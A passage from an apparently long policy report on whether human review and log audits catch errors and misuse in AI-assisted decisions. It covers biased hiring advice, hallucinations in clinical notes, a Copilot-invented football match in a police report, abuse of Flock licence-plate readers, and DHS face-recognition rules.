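| Fair AI | 474 | Neither sex, but still Germans |
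| Generic AI | 477 | Men and Germans |

The professionals who used the generic AI favoured men, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They were as likely to follow its advice as the other group was to follow advice from the fair system. So the choice of software changed the outcome, and the professionals' own review did not cancel the bias.

This happened even though participants ignored much of the advice. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. They therefore lost most of the benefit of the AI's predictions but still adopted some of its bias.

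That result casts doubt on a common measure of good oversight. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign that human review is meaningful. The professionals in this experiment disagreed with the AI constantly, so an agency that judged its oversight by counting overrides would have considered it excellent.

The experiment has clear limits. Recruiters earned about €6 on average and were rewarded for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination. An official with a duty to prevent discrimination might have tried harder. The AI gave grades, and people may treat a chatbot's fluent paragraph differently. Gaudeul and colleagues present many of their effects only as graphs, so the exact size of the swing towards men is hard to state.

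Thirteen of the participants later gave interviews or joined workshops. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Recruiters can hardly improve if they never learn which of their overrides were mistakes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which would require someone to monitor their decisions.

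### Whether reviewers stay alert

Short experiments test people who are new to a tool, but a nurse may use the same chatbot every day for a year. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on the effects of AI use over time. People who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more than people whom it helped think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece that does not report the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it supports the claim that reliance weakens users' review but does not show by how much.

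Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each good answer gives users a reason to check the next one less carefully, and serious failures may be too rare to make them cautious again. If so, an organisation that tests its reviewers in the first week will overestimate how many errors they catch in the fiftieth.

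It may help if users make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion. Green cites experiments in which this improved the joint performance of people and algorithms. A doctor, for example, might write down her diagnosis before she reads the chatbot's. This takes time, though, and a doctor whom nobody checks can easily skip it.

### What readers leave in a clinical note

A study of AI-written medical notes can be used to estimate the errors that imperfect review would leave in place. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 combinations of prompt and workflow, each on 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Two clinicians compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Errors counted as major if they could change the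 patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The clinicians found that 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) were hallucinations, meaning statements that the transcript did not support, and that 84 of these (44%) were major. The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

Suppose that a hospital's software writes a batch of notes with 10,000 sentences in total, and makes errors at the same rates:

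Major hallucinations = 10,000 × 84 ÷ 12,999 ≈ 65

Notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, so the batch contains about 346 notes. If the doctors who sign them catch half of the major hallucinations, about 32 stay in the patients' records, or roughly one for every eleven notes.

The omission percentages apply to sentences spoken in the consultation. There are about 38,000 of these in 346 consultations, which gives about 220 major omissions, though several of the missing sentences may concern the same fact. Applying the percentages to the same 10,000 sentences would wrongly give 58.

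| | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 65 | 220 |
| Left if doctors catch half | 32 | 110 |
| Left if doctors catch nine in ten | 6 | 22 |

Doctors will probably catch a smaller share of the omissions than of the false statements. A false sentence may strike the doctor as odd when she reads the draft, but to notice an omission she has to remember what the patient said. She could replay the recording, but that takes as long as the consultation did, and typing the note herself might be quicker. In practice she will check the draft against her memory, which gets worse if she leaves her notes until the evening.

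The error rates are uncertain too. One workflow that performed badly produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. One of the better prompts produced one major hallucination and 10 major omissions in its 25 notes. At that rate, the hospital's batch would contain about 14 major hallucinations and 138 major omissions. Asgari and colleagues list their affiliation in the preprint as Tortus AI, a London company, and were testing their own system for generating notes. Other researchers have reported much worse results. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

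Notes that doctors write themselves also contain mistakes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate of at least one error and four omissions per note on average. The AI drafts in their study averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. Different people counted the errors in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but a hospital might be no worse off with AI drafts even if its doctors reviewed them poorly.

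The hospital still would not know whether its doctors were catching the errors. A false sentence disappears from the note if the doctor corrects it, but if she misses it, the next doctor has no reason to doubt it. Unless the hospital checks a sample of its notes, it will hear only about the errors that harm a patient visibly enough for someone to trace the harm back to the note.

To measure how many errors its doctors catch, the hospital needs the recording, the first draft and the signed note. The recording shows what was wrong with the draft, and the signed note shows whether the doctor put it right:

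Share caught = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors left)

Checking a tenth of the batch, about 35 notes, would turn up only six or seven major hallucinations in the drafts. If doctors had corrected three out of six, the true share they correct could plausibly be anything from 12% to 88%. For a more precise estimate, the hospital would have to keep sampling for months or give doctors practice notes with known errors. It should not plant errors in real patients' notes, since a doctor might miss them.

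### The football match that never took place

In the notes example, one tired doctor reads each draft. At West Midlands Police in England, several senior people could have caught a chatbot's error, but a false statement still reached the public body the force was advising.

The force was advising a safety group at Birmingham City Council about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October, and the police wrote a report for that meeting. The report stated that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

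Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, gave the official account in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He reports that someone at the force told inspectors the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The commander who prepared the report had approval from the most senior level of the force. But some of the report's material had never gone through the force's intelligence unit, where staff were responsible for validating such claims, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the match took no part in preparing it.

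The group gave its original advice eight days before the report, and the police briefing that day did not mention the invented match. But Cooke writes that the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The group's chair also said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, which he does not attribute to AI. One was the claim that 5,000 officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, when Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200. He concludes that confirmation bias affected how the force assessed the fans. This bias makes people bad at checking evidence for what they already believe, whether or not AI produced it.

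Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. *Oral evidence* (2026), from Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, records that he repeated this to the committee on 6 January 2026, when he appeared with the assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara. Guildford later wrote to the committee to apologise. Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports that the two men had blamed a faulty Google search, but that the error came from Copilot.

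The committee accepted that the force's leaders had not lied. *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban*, in The Jewish Chronicle, reports its finding that the use of Copilot "was unauthorised and not initially disclosed" to either of them. But the committee criticised the force's checks, which had let them give MPs wrong information twice. Harris (2026) reports in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the committee also traced further inaccurate evidence to Copilot, and that the affair had by then forced Guildford out. In Detroit, the blame had fallen on people of lower rank.

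Anyone could have looked up the West Ham fixture in a minute, but nobody did, and the force's leaders could not tell from the finished report that AI had contributed to it. By the time of his letter, Cooke's inspectors had conducted 20 interviews and received about 200 documents, though their inquiry covered much more than this error. Few police reports get that much attention, so the case cannot show how often such errors go unnoticed.

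### Too few people to check

Careful review takes time, and some organisations no longer have enough staff for it. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff.

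A reviewer who spends three minutes on each output can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If an agent produces 1,000 a day, the department needs six or seven reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than 30 seconds for each, and her approval would appear on all 1,000 whether or not she had read them. It would then be safer to admit that nobody reviews the output than to sign off on it, because other people would know not to rely on the output.

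Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and let them work without a person involved only where an agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected zone within them. Staff would monitor the networks and tools continuously. He would therefore replace user review with monitoring, the reverse of what defenders of user review propose.

USDA may not meet his demanding conditions. He cited the department's protected zone as an example, but most of USDA's listed AI uses had started without the required security authorisation. Network monitoring also catches only some kinds of failure. It may show that an agent has opened a database it should not touch, but not that the agent's summary of a farmer's application left out a field.

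Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop at the same event. He stressed the threat that AI poses to security and argued that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences. That is a good reason to want human reviewers, but an agency may not have enough of them. It can then limit the number of AI outputs to what its staff can read, or reserve their time for the outputs that could do the most harm.

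### When the user's review is enough

The errors that get past users depend on three quantities:

Errors that get through = number of uses × errors per use × (1 − share caught)

An organisation can count how often an approved tool is used and estimate its error rate by testing it, but it usually does not know what share of the errors users catch. It does not need that figure if the result would be tolerable even if users caught nothing. For example, if a hospital's chatbot shortens 5,000 routine letters a month and spoils 50 of them, some recipients will be confused and the hospital will get a few extra phone calls. The hospital does not need to monitor the staff who read those letters before sending them.

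Even where uncaught errors would do serious harm, the user's review can be the main safeguard if she has something reliable to check against and enough time to check. The VA inspectors who compared Copilot's output with their own documents had both. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check a draft note for false statements but is less able to spot omissions. In these cases the hospital does not have to monitor every use, but it has to measure periodically how many errors its reviewers catch, including after they have grown used to the tool.

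User review offers much less protection when a doctor asks a chatbot which of two patients should get the last bed. She has no document to check the answer against, and reading it may change her own judgement. She could write down her choice before asking and keep it with the chatbot's answer. A colleague could later compare these records across many cases to see how often the chatbot changed doctors' minds, and whether the patients were better off when it did.

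## Do audits of logs catch and deter misuse?

The best-documented test of whether audits catch and deter misuse comes from Flock Safety's roadside cameras, which use AI to read licence plates. The software logs each police search with a stated reason, and since 2025 campaigners, journalists and some police forces have examined many of these logs.

### What a search shows and who was meant to check it

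An officer who types in a plate number sees where and when the cameras photographed that car. She can also search for cars by appearance, such as white minivans with bumper stickers, or put a car on a "hot list" and get an alert each time it passes a camera. According to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, the company has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month. Most agencies share their cameras widely, so one search can cover thousands of local networks. An officer who repeats a search every day can soon learn where the driver works, shops and sees a doctor.

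*Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) lists the log's columns, which include the officer's name and agency, the plate, the period and number of cameras searched, the time, the reason and the case number. Van Pelt, a fierce critic of Flock, runs Have I Been Flocked, a website where people can look up their own plate in logs that police have released. The log held nearly everything an auditor would want, but officers typed the reason themselves and could leave the case number blank.

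The officer's own agency had a record of her searches and could have checked them. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, said in 2025 that every agency whose cameras a search covered also received the log of it, so those agencies could have checked too. But EFF found that outside officers commonly search a single city's cameras hundreds of thousands of times a month. Reading 200,000 entries at a minute each would take about 3,300 hours, which is more than twenty people working full time for a month.

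Langley told Forbes in 2025 that he did not think it was Flock's job "to police the police." Flock let each agency write its own rules, and The Washington Post reports that only thirteen states require police to audit how officers use licence-plate readers.

### What outsiders found in the logs

EFF used public-records requests to obtain records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. A few releases covered so many searches because each agency's log also listed other agencies' searches of its cameras. EFF looked for protest-related terms in the reasons given for searches and compared the dates with known demonstrations. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, and police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, had logged at least 38. Some searches concerned possible crimes, such as the 22 that an officer in Wichita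 ran after a tip that someone might harm protesters, but in most cases the officer named no offence.

In a May 2026 follow-up, EFF reported that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether families lived in the school district. These were over half of their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. The officers openly recorded the reason as "residency verification" or "RV", and school officials defended the practice. The log revealed a use that the institution approved of but most parents would not have expected.

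Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance?* responds to EFF by arguing that the term "mass surveillance" requires evidence of widespread, indiscriminate monitoring. The company has a point about the protest searches, which were fewer than one in 10,000 of the searches EFF examined. But EFF could count only the searches for which officers had mentioned a protest. For about 20% of the searches, or roughly 2.4 million, officers gave a vague reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query", and the purpose can't be determined from the reason alone.

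Other logs were worse. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that the three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and apparently no one noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, a local campaign group said that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case.

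A specific reason can mislead too. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background", which looked like a check on a job applicant. Their chief told EFF that the investigator had chosen her words badly and was looking into a possible breach of a protective order. An auditor with only the log could not have verified the chief's explanation.

All of these findings come from the agencies whose logs became public. AZCIR, an investigative newsroom in Arizona, warns in *Arizona police access Flock's national database for free, and with no contract* that Have I Been Flocked has logs from only a fraction of agencies. AZCIR's count of more than 110,000 searches by Arizona agencies without a paid contract is therefore probably far too low.

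### Officers who tracked their partners

In August 2026 The Washington Post reported that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of licence-plate readers. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a current or former partner, a partner's new partner, or a woman he wanted to meet. Who first noticed the misuse varied, as three of the cases show.

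The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, used licence-plate readers to look up the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to logs on the website Have I Been Flocked. As chief, he led the agency that was supposed to check his searches. In July 2024 he told his former girlfriend that he had used the system but would not look again. She asked a court for a restraining order in August 2025, but the judge refused, saying she had no evidence of stalking. The logs could have supplied it, but she had no access to them at the time and only later found his searches on the website. State investigators arrested the chief in November 2025 on charges of stalking, harassment and misusing licence-plate readers. He died in April 2026, before trial, so no court ruled on the charges.

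In Niceville, Florida, internal investigators found that an officer had run 192 improper searches of an automated licence-plate reader (ALPR) system, some to track his former partner, who was also an officer. He pleaded no contest to computer misuse, stalking and battery, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received probation. Of the three cases, this is the most favourable to auditing, because *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) credits an internal audit with discovering the searches. The officer told The Washington Post that nearly everyone in the department misused the system and that supervisors did not audit it enough. He had an obvious motive to say so, and his chief replied that an audit had found only one person breaking the rules.

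The third case began in October 2025 with a complaint from the former wife of a police officer in Katy, Texas. A grand jury indicted him in April 2026 for stalking and misuse of official information, and he has pleaded not guilty. The Institute for Justice puts the alleged searches at more than 2,000 over eleven months. According to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits*, however, prosecutors allege misuse over five months, from November 2024 to April 2025. The department has no record of auditing his searches before the complaint. A written requirement for monthly random audits and quarterly audits of every user first appears in a policy file from 25 September 2025, after the alleged misuse ended.

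Logs supplied evidence in all three cases, as Flock Safety would expect, but in two of them nobody is known to have acted on the log until the victim complained. A random 1% sample of the logged searches would almost certainly have included at least one of the chief's 600, but somebody would have had to draw the sample and question the chief about that search.

Outsiders have also detected some of the cases. The Institute for Justice says that reporters' questions led to investigations in Sarasota, Florida, and Jefferson Parish, Louisiana. Van Pelt's *Sunlight for the Surveillers* reports that members of the public who read Joplin's published logs found a suspected stalking case that fourteen months of agency oversight had missed. In Milwaukee, the police department assigned an internal-affairs detective to investigate an officer's misuse of Flock. Prosecutors later charged the detective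 with misconduct too, alleging that he had used the system to track people himself.

### Why the known cases give no rate of misuse

Flock Safety calls publicly reported misuse rare, given more than eight years of operation, over 6,000 agencies and 140,000 monthly users who together search millions of times a month. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in the company, told The Washington Post that the cases were "an infinitesimally small number". The newspaper's 46 Flock cases do amount to only one for every 3,000 monthly users. But that is the rate of misuse only if someone caught every offender:

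Number of offenders = known offenders ÷ share of offenders found

| Share of offenders found | Implied offenders | Share of 140,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.03% |
| One in ten | 460 | 0.3% |
| One in a hundred | 4,600 | 3% |

The known cases cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Even the first row is rough, because the 46 cases built up over several years, while the 140,000 figure counts users active in a single month. Counting searches instead of officers does not solve the problem, because dividing the known improper searches by the total treats every search marked "inv" as legitimate.

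The Institute for Justice's list is longer than the newspaper's but no better suited to calculating a rate. A version with entries up to September 2026 contains 197 incidents. The institute, which is suing Norfolk and San Jose over their cameras, compiled the list from media reports and public records, so it omits incidents that never became public. About thirty of the incidents are errors, such as a camera misreading a digit and officers stopping an innocent driver. Others are breaches of data-sharing rules, and some involve other companies' systems. Entries range from a single traffic stop to more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by out-of-state authorities. The institute also files an Indiana case under December 2025, although the alleged searches ran from January to August 2026.

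More than 80 of the 197 entries carry dates from July to September 2026. This probably reflects closer scrutiny rather than a sudden rise in officers misusing the cameras, because several forces had just started using new audit software and reporters had started asking questions. Georgia appears far more often than any other state, but that may also be the result of closer scrutiny, since the state has made misuse of the system a crime and its investigators have pursued many cases.

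An audit of one agency can come closer to measuring how often searches are misuse. CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired* reports that the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches in 2026 and flagged 85 (11%) as suspicious. The office fired three employees, and four more resigned while under investigation. CBS News does not say how auditors chose the 758 searches. If they started with ones that already looked odd, 11% is much too high an estimate for the whole office.

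The number of people is more informative. The office had 124 users, and one of the seven who left apparently had no account and asked a colleague to run a search for her. If the other six were all users, about 5% of the county's users lost or left their jobs over the searches, roughly 150 times the national figure from known cases. Hall County may have had an unusually bad problem or looked unusually hard for one, so its rate can't be applied to the whole country. But it shows how far a count of publicised cases can fall below what a determined auditor finds.

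### Fixed reasons and thinner shared logs

Flock changed what officers enter, what other agencies can see and how supervisors find suspicious searches in several steps.

| When | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agencies can make officers enter a case number | Optional |
| December 2025 | Officers choose an offence type from a fixed menu | Required for every search |
| December 2025 | Names, plates and typed reasons disappear from the logs that agencies see of outside searches | Applied by the company |
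| April 2026 | Audit Assistance, software that flags unusual searches | Optional |
| August 2026 | Flock announces compulsory case codes, Audit Assistance and automatic lockouts | Due by the end of 2026 |

The fixed menu stopped entries like "la la la la", but officers could still choose a false reason. In Haines City, Florida, investigators allege that an officer searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that he allegedly gave reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under criminal investigation. He reportedly told investigators that he wanted to know where his children were. Police have arrested him, but the report mentions no verdict.

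A false entry of this kind is still more useful to an auditor than "inv", which is too vague to disprove. She can ask to see the drugs case, and the officer will have none to show her. The menu therefore helps auditors who follow up individual entries, but it may leave people who only count reasons by category worse off, because the totals will make the searches look more orderly than they were.

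In July 2025, Flock also added filters in California that block searches when the stated reason contains terms about immigration or reproductive health care. Van Pelt says that the company does not log these blocked searches, so an officer can choose another reason and try again. If he is right, auditors lose some of the best evidence of attempted misuse, such as an officer entering a forbidden reason and then searching for the same plate under "theft" a minute later.

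The other change in December 2025 followed a series of leaks in which some police forces released logs without removing the plates. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, Have I Been Flocked said it held data on more than 2.3 million plates. Flock told police customers by email that the network logs would no longer contain officers' names, the plates they searched, descriptions of vehicles or typed reasons. It said this was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". A police force told someone who had requested its logs that the change took effect on 11 December.

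These safety concerns have some merit. A suspect who finds his plate in a published log learns that police are looking for him. The release also exposed people who were not suspects. Van Pelt himself describes an entry in which someone pasted the record of a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case-number field. But 404 Media points out that Flock could have hidden these details in just the copies that agencies release to the public. Instead it withheld them from the police forces that own the cameras.

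Agencies can evidently still see their own officers' searches, because several have audited them since the change. But they have lost much of their ability to check what outsiders do with their cameras. Suppose a detective searches for his former wife, who lives in another town. Before the change, her local police could have seen his name and her plate in their log. Now only his own department can, and it may have less reason to check on her behalf. In February 2026 the company assured Californian agencies, in an email reproduced on Palo Alto's city website, that each instance of data sharing was "fully visible at all times to every agency" (Flock Safety (2026) also mentions the audit logs in this connection). That is true only if an instance can count as fully visible when an agency cannot see who searched for whom.

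Removing license plates from shared logs also makes it harder for victims to find out for themselves that someone has searched for them. The Institute for Justice describes a woman in Stow, Massachusetts, who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive former partner, a police officer. She used Have I Been Flocked to discover that he had allegedly been searching for her, which she could not have learned from a shared log without plates.

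Publication has also affected what officers write. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be as Vague as Permissible* reports that, after the leaks, police were advised to reveal as little as possible about why they searched. Vague entries protect investigations from outsiders, but they also give the department's own auditor less information. A department could avoid this conflict by recording the full reason for its auditors and publishing only the category.

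### Compulsory audits

Audit Assistance checks for patterns across log entries instead of reviewing each entry separately. It flags an officer who repeatedly searches for the same plate or searches while off duty. It can also flag a plate that an officer has searched under several case numbers, according to Kantra (2026). About a third of Flock's customers had turned it on by August 2026. Langley then announced that every police customer would have to use it by the end of the year.

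Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards* describes how the new system should work:

1. The officer enters a case code before searching. In an emergency her agency can bypass this step, but the software flags the search for review.
2. Audit Assistance compares her activity with the company's criteria for abnormal behaviour.
3. If she meets them, the software locks her out.
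4. An administrator at her agency reviews the account and decides whether to restore access.

The lockout fixes a weakness of periodic audits, which may not find a stalker until months after he started. But a detective looking for a fugitive may also search for one plate every day and at odd hours. Strict criteria could lock her out in the middle of a case, and administrators might start restoring accounts without asking many questions. An officer who looks up his former wife once a week may never trigger looser criteria. Flock has not published how many alerts are false or how much misuse its software misses.

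Flock also cut its recommended retention period for plate records from 30 days to seven, though agencies can choose a different one. The shorter period would have done little to hinder the Braselton chief, who sometimes searched dozens of times a week.

Civil liberties groups criticized the changes. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* calls for an independent evaluation of the audit software and says that officers easily got around earlier requirements to give a reason. The Institute for Justice (2026) called the changes "window dressing" and, citing its Norfolk lawsuit, argued that understaffed auditors cannot review logs effectively. Both objections apply to the case code, which helps only if somebody compares it with the case file, because an officer can enter a real case number from an unrelated burglary.

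Early results suggest that audits catch misuse when agencies carry them out. Flock said that a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in July 2026 after its audit software flagged signs of misconduct. Bibb County's sheriff credited the software with exposing three former deputies, whom his office arrested in August. By mid-November, CBS News' *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system* (2026) had counted more than three dozen law enforcement officials arrested or charged since August over alleged misuse of licence-plate readers. Few of these cases have reached a verdict. Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Tool Identifies Misuse Across Multiple Cases* (2026) claims terminations and arrests across the country but gives no totals, and no outsider has separated the software's contribution from that of reporters, complainants and ordinary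 audits.

Another limit of the log is that it identifies the account used for a search, but not the person using it. IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* reports that auditors in Savannah, Georgia, found 983 searches for 97 plates on one officer's account. She told investigators that her husband, an agent with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had run most of them. He admitted asking for her login and said that everyone he searched for was a target of his agency. Only these interviews could establish who had been using the account. Savannah's police did not share their data with ICE. The department fired the officer, but prosecutors did not charge her. Flock has since made a second login step compulsory, which makes a stolen password harder to use but does not stop an officer from sharing the code.

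Simple checks can also find unusual users without special software. *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (Livingston, 2026) reports that one deputy in Macon County, North Carolina, made 28% of the searches in the county's log over two years. A table of searches per officer would have put him at the top and given a supervisor a reason to ask about it. The table alone would not have shown misuse, because a small force might have one officer who does most of its investigations. The sheriff's office fired him for misuse in October 2026, three months after the county cancelled its contract with Flock. State investigators are still examining his case.

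### Whether audits deter

Hall County's sheriff, Gerald Couch, blamed both his profession and Flock for the misuse he found. He said too many officers had "used the time without oversight to misuse the system". He assumed they would have behaved better if someone had been checking, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Logging alone did not stop the officers in the known cases, most of whom searched under their own names. According to a police affidavit in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*, a colleague in Orange City, Florida, saw a woman's licence plate on an officer's screen and warned him that he could get in trouble. The officer replied that he knew and was going to stop. He later pleaded no contest to unauthorised use of computers and received five years' probation. But these cases don't show how often logging deters misuse, because they don't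 include officers who considered a search and decided against it.

Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of getting caught, and penalties vary widely. In California, a former deputy received six years in prison in February 2026 after a jury convicted him of stalking, unauthorised access to data and other charges. In Oklahoma City, a sergeant who had run searches for personal reasons over several months received a three-day suspension. A sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho, repeatedly searched for his wife's car and said he was testing the system's reliability. Idaho's attorney general brought no charges and said the state had no separate offence of misusing licence-plate readers, though at least eight other states have one.

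A rise in arrests doesn't show whether audits deter misuse either. Suppose 200 officers misuse the system in a year and auditors catch 10% of them, or 20. If a better audit deters half of the offenders and catches half of the rest, the number caught rises to 50 even though misuse has halved. Newspaper readers who see more cases might conclude that the audits had failed.

Auditors would need to apply the same test to searches from before and after the change. Flock's logs should make this possible, because the company says it keeps them permanently. An agency could run Audit Assistance over its searches from 2025 and 2027 and have someone investigate a random sample of the flagged and unflagged searches from each year. By 2027, offenders may have learned how to avoid being flagged, so the investigators would have to check case files as well. They would also have to account for other changes,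 such as Hall County's cut from 124 users to 24 after its audit. Misuse would probably fall there even if the audit deterred none of the remaining users. No agency or researcher seems to have published such a comparison for Flock or any other AI search system.

The nearest figures come from an FBI database that is not an AI system. The bureau searches communications that US intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad, and some of its searches use Americans' names or phone numbers. In 2021 it began to require a written, case-specific justification before staff could read the results of those searches. It also stopped including this data in searches by default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to official statistics, searches about Americans fell from roughly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the year after, although a few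 large batches in one cyber investigation made up more than half of the first figure. The FBI's own auditors found that 18% of searches broke the rules before the changes and 4% afterwards, which suggests that such measures can change behaviour. But the bureau made several changes at once and audited itself, so it is unclear how much the written justification contributed. Many of the improper searches also came from staff who misunderstood the rules, and asking for a reason is more likely to stop them than someone who misuses the system deliberately, such as an officer tracking his former wife.

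## Can an institution be held to rules it can change?

An auditor needs a rule to compare the logs with, and often the organisation under audit wrote that rule. The organisation can relax the rule, withdraw it or leave people unsure whether it still applies. US immigration agencies' use of Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning phone app, is one of the better-documented cases.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use it too. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app compares the picture with images the government holds, such as passport and visa photographs. If nothing matches, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search another database. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, the app can return a name, a date of birth, possible citizenship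 status and family relationships. CBP keeps every face photograph and fingerprint for fifteen years, even if the search found no match or the person is a US citizen.

### The 2023 directive

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of both agencies, issued Directive 026-11 on face recognition in September 2023. State of Illinois' *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a complaint that the state filed jointly with the city of Chicago, lists its main requirements:

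- DHS had to test every use for unintended bias.
- US citizens could opt out of face recognition for purposes other than law enforcement, unless another rule authorised or required it.
- Agents could not treat face recognition as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement.
- The department's privacy, civil rights and information offices had to review every new and existing use.

Human examiners also had to check potential matches before anyone acted on them, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. The directive had no special safeguards for children.

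The directive would not have banned Mobile Fortify. DHS could have argued that immigration agents on the street were enforcing the law, so citizens had no right to opt out. But an agent who detained someone purely because of a match would have broken the rule, and three offices would have had to review the app.

It is unclear when the directive stopped applying. In 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, found that the directive was no longer on the DHS website. DHS could not confirm to the board's staff that it was still official policy, and the staff recommended that DHS restore it or issue a similar one. Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS had rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, about four months before agents began using the Mobile Fortify app. The timing does not prove that DHS withdrew the directive to make way for the app.

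A supervisor can hardly discipline an agent under a rule that the agent's own department cannot confirm. The uncertainty also makes an oversight gap hard to measure, because nobody outside the department can tell which uses broke its rules.

DHS classed the app as high-impact, according to a report by three advocacy groups described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. The minimum practices in Vought's 2025 memorandum therefore still applied to the app, unless DHS waived them. Those practices include testing and human oversight but do not expressly forbid an agent to act on a match alone. The groups, which oppose the technology, say ICE officials have treated a match as conclusive and could disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it.

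### The privacy review

DHS staff reviewed the Mobile Fortify app in February 2025 by completing a privacy threshold analysis, a form used to decide whether a system needs a fuller review. The privacy officers of both agencies concluded that the app "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment and a System of Records Notice". The assessment would have examined the risks, and the notice would have told the public what records the government keeps and how people can challenge them.

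ICE did not publish a separate assessment of the app and instead pointed to a 2019 assessment of its enforcement database. An agency does not need a new assessment for every new phone, and ICE could say that the app only speeds up identity checks its agents already made. But Biometric Update objects that the 2019 document covers people ICE already knew, whereas agents can point the app at any stranger.

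The government had been more careful with the airport system whose photographs Mobile Fortify searches. CBP published a 49-page assessment of that system in 2018. Citizens could decline to be photographed, and CBP kept the pictures of those who agreed only until it had verified their identity. Those rules did not carry over to the app. Citizens cannot refuse to be photographed with it, and CBP keeps their pictures for fifteen years.

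A later privacy document covers a version of the app for local police whom ICE has deputised. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that ICE's privacy office approved the document on 25 September 2025. The form gave 24 September as the launch date but described the project as still in development, so it is unclear whether the review came before or after the first use. More than 1,000 local agencies could receive the app. Some local police had access by June 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

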